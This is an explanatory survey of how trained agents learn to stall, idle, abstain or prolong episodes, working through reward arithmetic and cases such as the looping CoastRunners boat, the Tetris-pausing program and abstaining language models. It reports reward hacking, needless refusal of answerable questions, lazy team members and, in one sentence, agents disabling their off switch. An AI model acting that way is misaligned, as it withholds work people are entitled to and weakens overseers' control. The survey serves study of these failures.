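# Stalling, inaction and episode avoidance as learned strategies in trained agents

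## What it means for an agent to learn to do nothing

Reinforcement learning scores what a program does and makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Sometimes that behaviour is doing nothing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small language model on trivia questions under a rule that took points off for wrong answers. Within ten training updates, the model had nearly stopped answering, even on questions it still got right about 95% of the time when forced to answer.

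Simulated robots have learned to stand still, and coding agents can spend their time running commands that only wait. The causes and remedies differ, but the same few terms describe all these cases.

### Policy, return and the price of trying

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a parcel to a door. At each step it can move one square or wait. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of +1, hitting a shelf earns −1, and everything else earns 0. Training changes the robot's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its next action. An episode is one attempt, from the start square to whatever ends it.

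The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, calculates the effect for γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a robot that pauses for two steps on the way to the door loses about 0.02.

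Delivery and collision are both terminations, because an event in the task itself ends the episode. If neither has happened after, say, 50 steps, an outside limit ends the attempt, which is a truncation. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note on a widely used programming interface for such tasks, gives one reason for time limits, which is that an agent might otherwise wander in circles forever. But if the deadline is part of the task, as in a timed game, running out of time is a termination under the definitions in Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*.

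Waiting is the robot's null action, meaning that it leaves the task as it is. A robot that always waits reaches the time limit with a return of 0, which is the do-nothing baseline for this task. Suppose that early in training the robot delivers the parcel in one of every five attempts and hits a shelf in the other four. Ignoring discounting, the average return from trying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Waiting has the higher average return until the robot succeeds half the time, but a robot that always waits gets no practice at delivering. Many causes of learned inaction work by changing the return from either waiting or trying.

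### How a score changes a language model

A language model's policy is the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. An episode is one complete answer or, for an agent that uses tools, one complete run of commands. In a common family of training methods, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus a baseline, which is the group's average score. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) presents this as the central idea of these methods.

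The update then has a simple form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds up from first principles:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the model's parameters, A for the advantage, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and a larger advantage moves them further. Every token of the answer shares the same advantage, so the method does not single out the step that went wrong.

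Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, scoring +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Two attempts are right, five are wrong and one abstains, so the average score is −0.375. Subtracting this average from each score gives an advantage of +1.375 for the right answers, −0.625 for the wrong ones and +0.375 for the abstention. The update makes abstaining more likely, even though it scored 0, because most of the other attempts scored lower. On an easier question with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is +0.625 and the abstention has an advantage of −0.625. If all eight attempts abstain, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model.

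Two variants of this method are common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) usually also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's scores, while REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that training of this kind normally sets γ to 1 because it treats the answer as a unit. Delay by itself then doesn't lower a language model's reward, so a solution that takes 400 steps earns as much as one that takes 40, unless the designer penalises steps.

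A "strategy" here is a pattern of behaviour that training has made probable, and the word implies no intention. In a 2021 competition built on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters for points instead of progressing towards the game's goal. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Finds A Way* that these agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable. A language model may write out a reason for giving up, but giving up can count as a strategy without one.

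*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, and attributes the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. That fits the NetHack agents well, but it does not cover every case of learned inaction. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a maze task, SafeMaze, in which reaching the goal earns 1, retreating along a clear passage to a safe square earns 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. The reward ranks these outcomes as a designer would want, and every maze has a route to the goal. Even so, training with either GRPO or RLOO got stuck within a few updates, with the agent retreating in 100% of attempts.

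### Five forms of the behaviour

In the simplest form, idling, the agent takes null or useless actions throughout to avoid the penalty for effort. The simulated pedestrians in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) are penalized for the time they take and the energy they use. A pedestrian that has not yet learned the way incurs both penalties without reaching its goal, so it can learn to stand still instead. With a typical discount factor of around 0.99, standing still is even the best policy under that reward.

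An agent can also idle while still issuing commands. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes automatic checks that penalise a coding agent for "sleep" commands, commands that do nothing, commands that print fixed text, a third identical command in a row, and intermediate steps with no command. The checks only subtract points, so an agent cannot raise its score by satisfying them. They can also penalise reasonable behaviour, since a sleep command may be justified when a server needs time to start.

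An agent that delays does the task late and avoids the penalties for working in the meantime. The walking robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received its reward for being at a target only at the end of the episode, but it received penalties throughout, and larger ones when it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

An agent that asks needless questions leaves the next move to someone else and avoids committing to an interpretation that might be wrong. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks with missing information, gives usable definitions of such questions. A question is redundant if the agent has already asked it or has the answer, and unnecessary if the answer is stated in the task. Questioning is excessive if the agent asks at least three questions and its performance improves too little to justify them.

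A model can decline a request by refusing, because the request is harmful or breaks a rule, or by abstaining, because it is uncertain of the answer. Either way, it avoids the penalty for a bad answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) formalizes abstention as an extra token that the model can choose at any point. Choosing it stops the answer immediately, passes the question to a fallback and earns a fixed reward. The size of that reward controls how often the model abstains.

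The remaining form is keeping the episode from ending, which avoids either a final judgement or the loss of further reward. *DERAIL* (2020) gives a nearly minimal example. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. It should never leave if every step earns +1, and should leave immediately if every step earns −1. Dharna and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent from a 2016 experiment that likewise gained reward by prolonging the episode. It circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, never finished the race, and scored about 20% more than human players.

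### Inability, learned inaction and the justified stop

The warehouse robot might stand still for any of three reasons. It may be unable to find the door. It may be able to find the door, but training may have made it more likely to wait than to move. Or a forklift may be crossing its path, and the person it works for would want it to wait. These cases look the same from outside, but only the robot that cannot find the door needs more skill. The one that has learned to wait needs a different reward or training method, and the one waiting for the forklift needs no correction.

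A justified stop is a refusal, question, wait or early end that a well-informed principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) would have wanted. Training can produce justified stops as well as unjustified ones. Arora and colleagues developed a training method that keeps pushing towards success even when success is rare, and tested it on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students. Their most cautious model cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, mostly by declining to answer, and lost only 3.1 percentage points of correct answers compared with ordinary training. The silenced trivia model also declined to answer, but the questions it gave up included hundreds that it could nearly always get right. The two cases differ in what the principal would have got from an attempt.

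Whether an agent should ask a question also depends on the situation. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the reward for asking depends on whether the user's query was labeled ambiguous. Asking which year the user meant is useful when two years would fit, but a nuisance when the user has already named one.

Learned inaction can also lead to inability. The SafeMaze agent began with only slight training, and it stopped practising the mazes once it had settled on the safe square. After a while, such an agent may be truly unable to solve them.

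### Three tests for learned inaction

One way to test whether an inactive agent still has an ability is to force it to act. This can be easy with a language model. Che and colleagues had made the first token of each response a choice between answering and refusing, so they could remove the option to refuse and grade the answers. A correct answer is strong evidence that the model had not refused for lack of knowledge. A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that gave up early in training, as in SafeMaze, may never have learned the skill.

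Another way to tell whether an agent has learned to do nothing is to follow the behaviour through training and see whether it grows. Singh and Singh (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, trained an agent to adjust a box around an object in a photograph and to fire a stop signal when the box fitted. Under one version of the reward, the probability of firing the signal had collapsed by the 26th pass of training, and a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 0.490 to 0.035. A measurement from before training is essential because some models start out cautious. Before the penalties had taught it anything, a larger model that Che and colleagues tested answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Tracking the behaviour itself, and not just the reward, is also important because a model that loses points on average by answering will score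 higher as it answers less often.

The most direct way to test whether a reward causes inaction is to change it and retrain the agent. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), a simulated attacker on a computer network lost a point for every invalid action. It used only actions that were always valid, never tried the "connect" action, which was often invalid, and scored 0. Without the penalty it scored 283, and when invalid actions earned zero it scored 359. Singh and Singh eliminated the failure to stop by replacing one penalty on the box's movement with another. In SafeMaze, Arora and colleagues varied the reward for the safe square under RLOO. At 0.1 the agent almost never retreated, at 0.2 it still had some success but soon stopped improving, and at all tested values from 0.3 upwards it retreated every time.

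But changing the reward can give misleading results if it also makes the task easier to learn. The attacker that scored 359 may have learned skills that the attacker that scored 0 never had, so the improvement alone does not prove that the idle attacker was able to do better. The trivia experiment mostly avoids this problem. Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same random draws and removed only the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. In all three repetitions, the model kept answering the questions it knew.

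## Rewards that make it pay never to finish

Sometimes an agent gets the highest possible return by never finishing its task. Better training would not help then, because a more capable learner would only find the same policy sooner. A designer can often spot this fault in the reward without training an agent, by comparing the return for staying in the task with the return for finishing it.

### The break-even point

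Suppose an agent earns a reward c on every step it stays in the task and a single reward G when it finishes, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor γ, staying forever is worth

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 10. If the reward for finishing is 5, an agent that could finish on its next move gets twice as much by never finishing.

One might expect a compromise, in which the agent collects for a while and then finishes. Staying for n steps before finishing is worth

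c / (1 − γ) + γⁿ · [G − c / (1 − γ)]

The bracketed term is the return from finishing now minus the return from never finishing. The agent should finish at once if this term is positive, but every further step of delay raises the return if it is negative. In the example, the return is 5 for finishing immediately, about 8.2 for finishing after 100 steps and about 9.97 after 500, so the agent always does better by waiting longer.

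For a finishing reward of G = 5, the break-even per-step reward c is 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.999. Designers often raise γ so that distant rewards, such as the one for finishing, carry more weight in training, but this also raises the value of an endless series of small rewards. With no discounting and no time limit, any positive c eventually adds up to more than any G.

Few tasks give the same reward on every step, so in practice c is the average reward per step of the best loop the agent can find. Designers tend to overlook such loops.

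### Loops that pay

The best-known example is the boat race described first-hand in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets laid out along the course, not directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent instead circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. Finishing the race normally was therefore not the best policy, although the result does not prove that circling was.

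Krakovna and colleagues blame the points for targets, which they class as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way that is meant to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Dharna and colleagues point to the game environment. Without the lagoon, or with the targets laid out slightly differently, the boat would probably not have learned to circle. The explanations are compatible, since c depends on both the reward and the environment, but a designer who checked only the reward function would have missed the problem.

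An agent can also keep earning reward by letting its progress be undone and then making it again. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles between two armies, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some of those units regrow their shields over time, so agents could keep earning reward from a unit as long as they didn't destroy it. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units, let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

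Peter Whidden's agent for the game Pokémon Red earned a reward whenever the screen looked unlike any it had stored. The reward got the agent out of the first room, but it then stayed in a part of the starting town where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing "new" screens. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that the animations no longer earned a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This is good evidence that these rewards had been keeping it in that part of town.

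Language models that use tools can show a milder version of this problem. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that judges long pieces of work and can use tools to gather evidence before it decides. The model searched too much when it was rewarded for using tools whether or not its verdict was right, and too little when only the verdict was rewarded. The solution was to reward tool use only if the final verdict was correct. Extra searches before a correct verdict could still earn rewards, and *OpenReward* does not claim to have eliminated the problem.

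### Putting off a loss

When an episode is likely to end badly, delay can increase an agent's discounted return even if the steps themselves earn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 that arrives 500 steps from now counts as 10 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.07. An agent that is bound to lose therefore avoids almost all of the penalty's effect on its return by losing late. People also stall when they are losing, usually in the hope that their position will improve, but with discounting the agent benefits from delay even when the loss is certain.

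The most famous example of postponing a loss is a program that paused Tetris, described in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013). The program was designed to play old Nintendo games without being told their rules. It took a short recording of a person playing and looked for places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the values tended to go up, which it treated as a sign of winning. It then tried many sequences of button presses in an emulator and picked the ones that led to the most promising values.

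The agent played Tetris very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which probably counted as progress, so the agent stacked pieces quickly and haphazardly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

Pausing may have been rewarded in itself, as well as avoiding the loss. In another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspected that a paused game registered as modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept advancing. On its last life in that game, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it tried out possible futures, then resumed when it found a good one and quickly killed three monsters.

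The program learned its objective from the recording. The recording also made pausing available as a move, because the player had pressed start, which also pauses the game, to get through the menus. But the program chose its moves by search, and no training had made pausing more probable. The Tetris case is therefore good evidence that a poor objective can favour pausing, but it doesn't show how a trained policy comes to favour it.

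Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play *StarCraft II* with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. The agents played against the easiest built-in computer player. To win, a player must destroy all of the other side's buildings, but the agents played a faction whose buildings can lift off and move. The most successful agent moved its buildings out of attack range, which made it hard for the opponent to win before time ran out. It avoided constant losses this way, but none of the agents learned to win a single game.

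A win earns a higher reward than a tie, so floating away was not the best policy. But the rewards are the same as the warehouse robot's, so fighting is better than floating away only for an agent that wins more than half the time. For an agent that never won, a tie was the best result it could get. The tie rule turned a late defeat into a 0, but discounting alone could have had nearly the same effect. The agents took about three actions per second, or some 5,400 in half an hour. At γ = 0.999, a loss half an hour away would have a weight of less than 0.005.

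Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents on the game's running score, which goes up as workers mine resources. Most of these agents left their first workers mining and built nothing further, although doing more would have scored higher. In a smaller game that rewarded only collecting resources, the best agent learned to produce more workers and averaged 3,978, while a novice human tester averaged 6,880. So the agents trained on the running score were passive because they failed to learn, not because the reward favored passivity.

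Some game designers have anticipated stalling of this kind. In the Atari game Tennis, according to Farama Foundation's documentation, play does not start until the server presses a button, so a server that expects to lose most points does better to wait and keep its score of 0. Farama Foundation's two-agent version takes a point from any player who fails to serve within three seconds, to prevent indefinite stalling. The rule is a precaution, not evidence that any trained agent refused to serve. It also means that one player's loss is no longer always the other's gain.

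### When every step costs

A penalty per step reverses the incentive. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and γ is still 0.99, staying forever is worth −10, and an agent will accept a bad ending to avoid it. Suppose it can crash immediately for −5 or walk 100 steps to a goal worth 1. After discounting, the penalties on the walk add up to about 6.3 and the goal is worth only 0.37, so walking is worth about −6 and crashing is better.

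From ten steps away, the same walk is worth about −0.05, so the agent should head for the goal. A designer who tested the reward only from nearby starting points would miss the problem. The danger is also greater early in training, because an agent that has not learned the way wanders and takes many steps to reach even a nearby goal.

A step penalty is the obvious way to stop an agent from stalling, but the penalty for crashing must then be larger than the total step penalty for a genuine attempt to finish from the hardest starting point. Otherwise, the agent will learn to crash instead of waiting.

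### Loops that cost nothing

The remaining possibility is a step with zero reward. An agent gains nothing by going round in circles through such steps, but the mathematics of shortest paths shows why they can still cause trouble.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, study an agent that has to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost, with no discounting. Its moves can have random outcomes, and some costs can be negative, which makes them rewards. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise. An agent that stalls forever from even one state is therefore following an improper policy.

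They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting state. If moves have no random outcomes, this means that every state has a route to the destination and every loop that avoids it has a positive total cost. With a further technical condition on the available actions, they prove that some proper policy is optimal. They also prove that a standard method, which repeatedly updates each state's estimated cost from the estimates of the states that follow it, arrives at the right answer from any initial guess.

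A zero-cost loop breaks that guarantee. In their example, restated here with rewards instead of costs, an agent in state A can either finish for a reward of 1 or move to state B for a reward of 0. From B it can only move back to A, also for a reward of 0. The best policy is to finish from A, so both states have a true value of 1.

Suppose the initial estimate for both states is 5. At A, finishing is worth 1 but moving to B appears to be worth 5, so the estimate for A stays at 5. The estimate for B is copied from A, so it also stays at 5, and further updates never correct either estimate. An agent that acts on these estimates circles forever and receives no reward. If the reward for finishing were 0 instead of 1, circling would not be a mistake, because every policy would be equally good.

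The problem gets worse if loops can also have negative costs. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows that an improper policy may then be optimal and that the standard methods may not converge to the correct costs.

Discounting fixes the two-state example. At γ = 0.99, each round of updates cuts the false estimates by 1%, and after about 160 rounds moving to B no longer looks better than finishing. A small penalty per step also works, and without discounting, the total penalty for stalling forever is infinite. Discounting limits this total, however. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1, so an agent that expects to lose 5 by finishing would still do better to stall.

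Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that their results do not cover problems in which only the decision to stop carries a cost. Many language-model agents are trained on much the same kind of problem, because a checker grades the work only at the end and training uses no discounting.

*T1* (2026) describes a recent example, in which agents were trained to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. When an attempt ends, automatic tests check the result, and the reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20. Extra turns are not penalized and might lead to one more pass. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control, which *T1* attributes to the incentive to prolong attempts to pass more tests. Penalizing length did not reliably prevent this. Under one version of the penalty, attempts grew past 50 turns without levelling off.

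A larger model, with 122 billion parameters and no length penalty, behaved better. Its average attempt in training grew from about 10 turns to about 21 and then stopped growing, while its success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Much of the extra length was probably useful work. But its average on the benchmark rose from 31.5 turns before this training to 94 after it, and on six tasks that it failed to solve, it used between 164 and 473 turns and ran out of time. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used between 6 and 40 turns on those tasks, though the comparison is rough because the two models ran under different limits. *T1* acknowledges that the averages do not show whether the extra turns were productive.

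This is a weaker incentive than the one in the boat race. The boat could keep collecting reward in the lagoon, but a test can pass only once. Once a terminal agent has passed every test it can, it gains nothing from another turn, but it also has no reason to stop.

### The sign of a learned reward

Instead of writing a reward, designers can have the agent learn one from demonstrations, but the formula that turns demonstrations into rewards can reintroduce the same biases. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods in which a separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. For each step, the discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, with higher values for steps that look more like the expert's. The usual formulas for calculating the agent's reward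 from D differ in the sign of the rewards they produce.

| Reward for each step | Sign | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | The agent loops or makes tiny movements near the expert's path |
| log D | Never positive | The agent ends the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but mostly negative early in training | The agent often ends the episode early at first |

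The sign of the reward matters because these methods implicitly give a reward of zero for everything after the episode ends. The agent therefore collects more reward by prolonging the episode when every step's reward is positive, and by ending it sooner when every step's reward is negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues work through an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent takes the same route but goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The expert never goes back, so the discriminator gives that move a reward of about 0. But the move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30 each time, and the final move to the goal earns about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the route with the detour about 1.06. The direct route would be worth more only if the move from 1 to 2 earned less than about 0.01.

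The same bias can make a method look better than it is. One experiment replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave D = 0.5 for every step, so the agent received a constant positive reward and learned nothing from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated robot task that rewards staying in the episode, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good result on such a task may come more from the sign of the reward than from the demonstrations.

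The correction assigns a value to the time after an episode ends. The algorithm adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode terminates and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. If that reward is rₐ, finishing adds γrₐ / (1 − γ) to the return, where before it added nothing. Continuing and finishing then both lead to an endless stream of rewards, so the agent can compare them fairly. The absorbing state gets a high reward if the expert regularly finishes and the agent does not, because the discriminator then associates that state with the expert. It gets a low reward if the agent keeps falling over while the expert stays upright.

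The team tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the never-negative reward and no correction, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. With the full algorithm it learned quickly, even though the demonstrations, given by people wearing virtual-reality headsets, were noisy. The reward formula that can be positive or negative needed the correction too, because agents could otherwise end episodes early to escape the negative rewards.

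## Why agents settle on inaction while learning

An agent can also learn to do nothing under a reward that favours acting, if trying pays badly while the agent is still a beginner. Suppose success pays 10, failure costs 5 and waiting pays 0. An agent that succeeds with probability p can expect each try to earn

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Trying therefore breaks even at a success rate of one in three. An expert that succeeds 90% of the time averages 8.5 per attempt, so the best policy is to try. But a beginner that succeeds 5% of the time averages −4.25, so training teaches it to wait.

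Once the agent settles on waiting, it gets little of the practice that would make its attempts succeed. Suppose it still tries at random in one episode out of a hundred. In 2,000 episodes it makes 20 tries, and 19 fail. From these tries it correctly learns that waiting earns more reward at its current skill level.

Even if an agent that rarely tries suddenly became more skilled, it would take time to start trying more often. The average update towards trying is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the agent tries, so the update is about 25 times weaker at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.5.

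This agent would stop choosing inaction if it became more skilled, whereas the boat would have kept circling its lagoon. Similarly, the SafeMaze agent earned a higher average reward by heading for the goal than by retreating only if its success rate was above 40%.

A designer could lower the penalty for failure, but in the example the penalty would have to fall from 5 to about 0.5 before a beginner that succeeds 5% of the time would gain on average by trying. A penalty that low may be unacceptable if failure means a broken machine.

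### Charges for moving

An agent can avoid a penalty on movement or energy by standing still, but it can't avoid a penalty on every time step that way. Suppose a goal is worth 10, each step of movement carries a penalty of 0.1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A skilled agent that walks 20 steps to the goal scores 8. A beginner that wanders for all 100 steps loses 10 in penalties, so it would match the score of 0 for standing still only if it reached the goal on the last step every time.

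Standing still was the best policy for the simulated pedestrians that learned it, so they are not a clean example of this trap. A penalty for moving also does not always stop an agent. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), agents in a small grid world learned to reach a goal worth a reward of 50 despite a movement penalty of 1.

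### Safety limits

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit d:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

An agent that stands still usually has no collisions, so it satisfies any limit on them. Suppose the limit is one failure per hundred episodes on average. An expert that fails 1% of the time can attempt the task in every episode. A beginner that fails 95% of the time can attempt it in only about 1% of episodes, so it gets much less practice than the expert despite needing more.

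*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested agents trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for such problems, at different limits. As the limit fell, the agents failed less often and became more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, the agent learned nothing about the task and settled on not moving.

The paper attributes this to primacy bias, in which the agent overfits to its early experience, here largely heavy penalties. The agent then gathers data from only a narrow range of situations. The paper calls standing still a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists. That is correct only if some policy can do the task within so strict a limit; otherwise, standing still is the best policy available.

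Earlier researchers proposed resetting an agent to overcome primacy bias, but *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* warns that a reset could be catastrophic where safety is critical. Its method teaches the agent to represent how safe each state is, so that a few early failures don't make the agent avoid everything.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore studied a general penalty for changing the world, which they subtract from the task reward at every step:

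r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

If the baseline b is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, this led agents to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If b is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own work. Agents rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back. Neither problem appeared with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step.

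With this baseline, the null action never incurs a penalty. Suppose a task gives a reward of G and the least disruptive way of doing it causes a total deviation of D. Ignoring discounting, the task is worth G − βD, so doing nothing becomes optimal once β exceeds G/D. If G is 50 and D is 0.5, the threshold is 100. Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. Outside a test environment, a designer would rarely have such a score.

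Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an exact threshold for one version of the penalty. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards, which can be random. The agent's reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ is the null action, λ is the weight, and Qᵢ is the most the agent can expect to earn of the i-th other reward after taking the action. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn none of the other rewards. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then zero and the fraction equals 1. The goal itself pays 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching it. That is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67 and negative at any weight above 1, where the agents never finished.

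Discounting can make inaction more likely. At low discount factors, the other rewards depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that the penalty substantially discouraged movement.

Above these thresholds even an expert should do nothing, so inaction there is not a learning problem. But a beginner has a lower threshold because it succeeds less often and disturbs its environment more. Suppose an expert always gets a reward of 10 with a deviation of 1, while a beginner succeeds 5% of the time with a deviation of 2. The expert should act at any penalty weight below 10, but the beginner does better by waiting at any weight above 0.25. Between those values, the deviation penalty creates the same trap as a penalty for failure.

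Agents trained in SafeLife, a video game for testing side effects, tended to become inactive when the penalty for side effects was large. The game takes place on a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns before it leaves through an exit, but the task reward ignores other, fragile patterns nearby. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A penalty weight of 1 gave a reasonable compromise between performance and safety, but with larger weights the agents tended towards inaction and never completed their goals.

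In levels where new cells appeared at random, large penalties built up soon after the start, which discouraged the agents from starting new levels. When the only goal of a level was to reach the exit, even mild penalties left the agents almost unable to find it and made them no safer.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation, with its inaction baseline, to the same game. At a penalty weight of 0.1, their agent kept 98% of the return of an unpenalised agent and caused just over half the side effects. It became more conservative at 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving. These weights can't be compared with the threshold of 1 above because this version leaves out the division.

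Neither SafeLife experiment shows whether the inactive agents were stuck on a suboptimal policy or had found the best one. Both teams raised the penalty gradually during training, which gives an agent time to learn the task first. That should make agents less likely to get stuck, but it can't prevent inaction if the final penalty weight makes inaction optimal.

An inaction baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car, whose least disruptive action might be to take its hands off the wheel. Under attainable utility preservation, steering away from a crash counts as a large change. Penalizing only the loss of options would avoid this, but in one test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with that kind of penalty disabled their off switch to finish the task.

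### Lazy agents in teams

When a team shares one reward, a member can idle and still collect it. Researchers call such a member a lazy agent. Suppose an agent working alone succeeds 60% of the time. A skilled partner would raise this to 90%, but a beginner gets in the way and lowers it to 50%. The beginner earns more by idling than by trying to help, so it never becomes skilled.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in pairs of language models trained on mathematics (*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*). They examined an existing method, ReMA, in which a planner decides what to do next and a reasoner carries it out. The planner and reasoner are the same model with different instructions. They take turns, and the only reward depends on the final answer.

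In one example, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner replied with a blank message and then repeated the wrong total.

To measure laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. A wrong message can also have a large influence, so this method doesn't measure usefulness. But the reasoner's blank messages and the steady decline in its influence during training are good evidence that it had learned to contribute less.

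The effect on accuracy was less clear. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Instructions forbidding empty or trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training update. ReMA uses a version of GRPO that averages each attempt's update over its number of turns, T. If a turn would contribute Z to the update without averaging, it contributes Z/T with it. For two attempts with the same reward, one short (S) and one long (L), the sizes of these contributions compare as

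short / long = (T_L / T_S) · (|Z_S| / |Z_L|)

If one attempt takes two turns and another takes six, a turn in the shorter attempt has the larger effect unless the longer attempt's Z is at least three times as big. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied messages had fewer turns than the rest. When these lazy attempts succeeded, they therefore tended to get more reinforcement per turn, although the reward itself did not favour them.

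The paper says the averaging also favours short attempts over long ones when both fail, but its formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number also strengthens the push away from a short failure. The averaging can therefore explain why successful lazy attempts spread, but not why training failed to suppress the unsuccessful ones.

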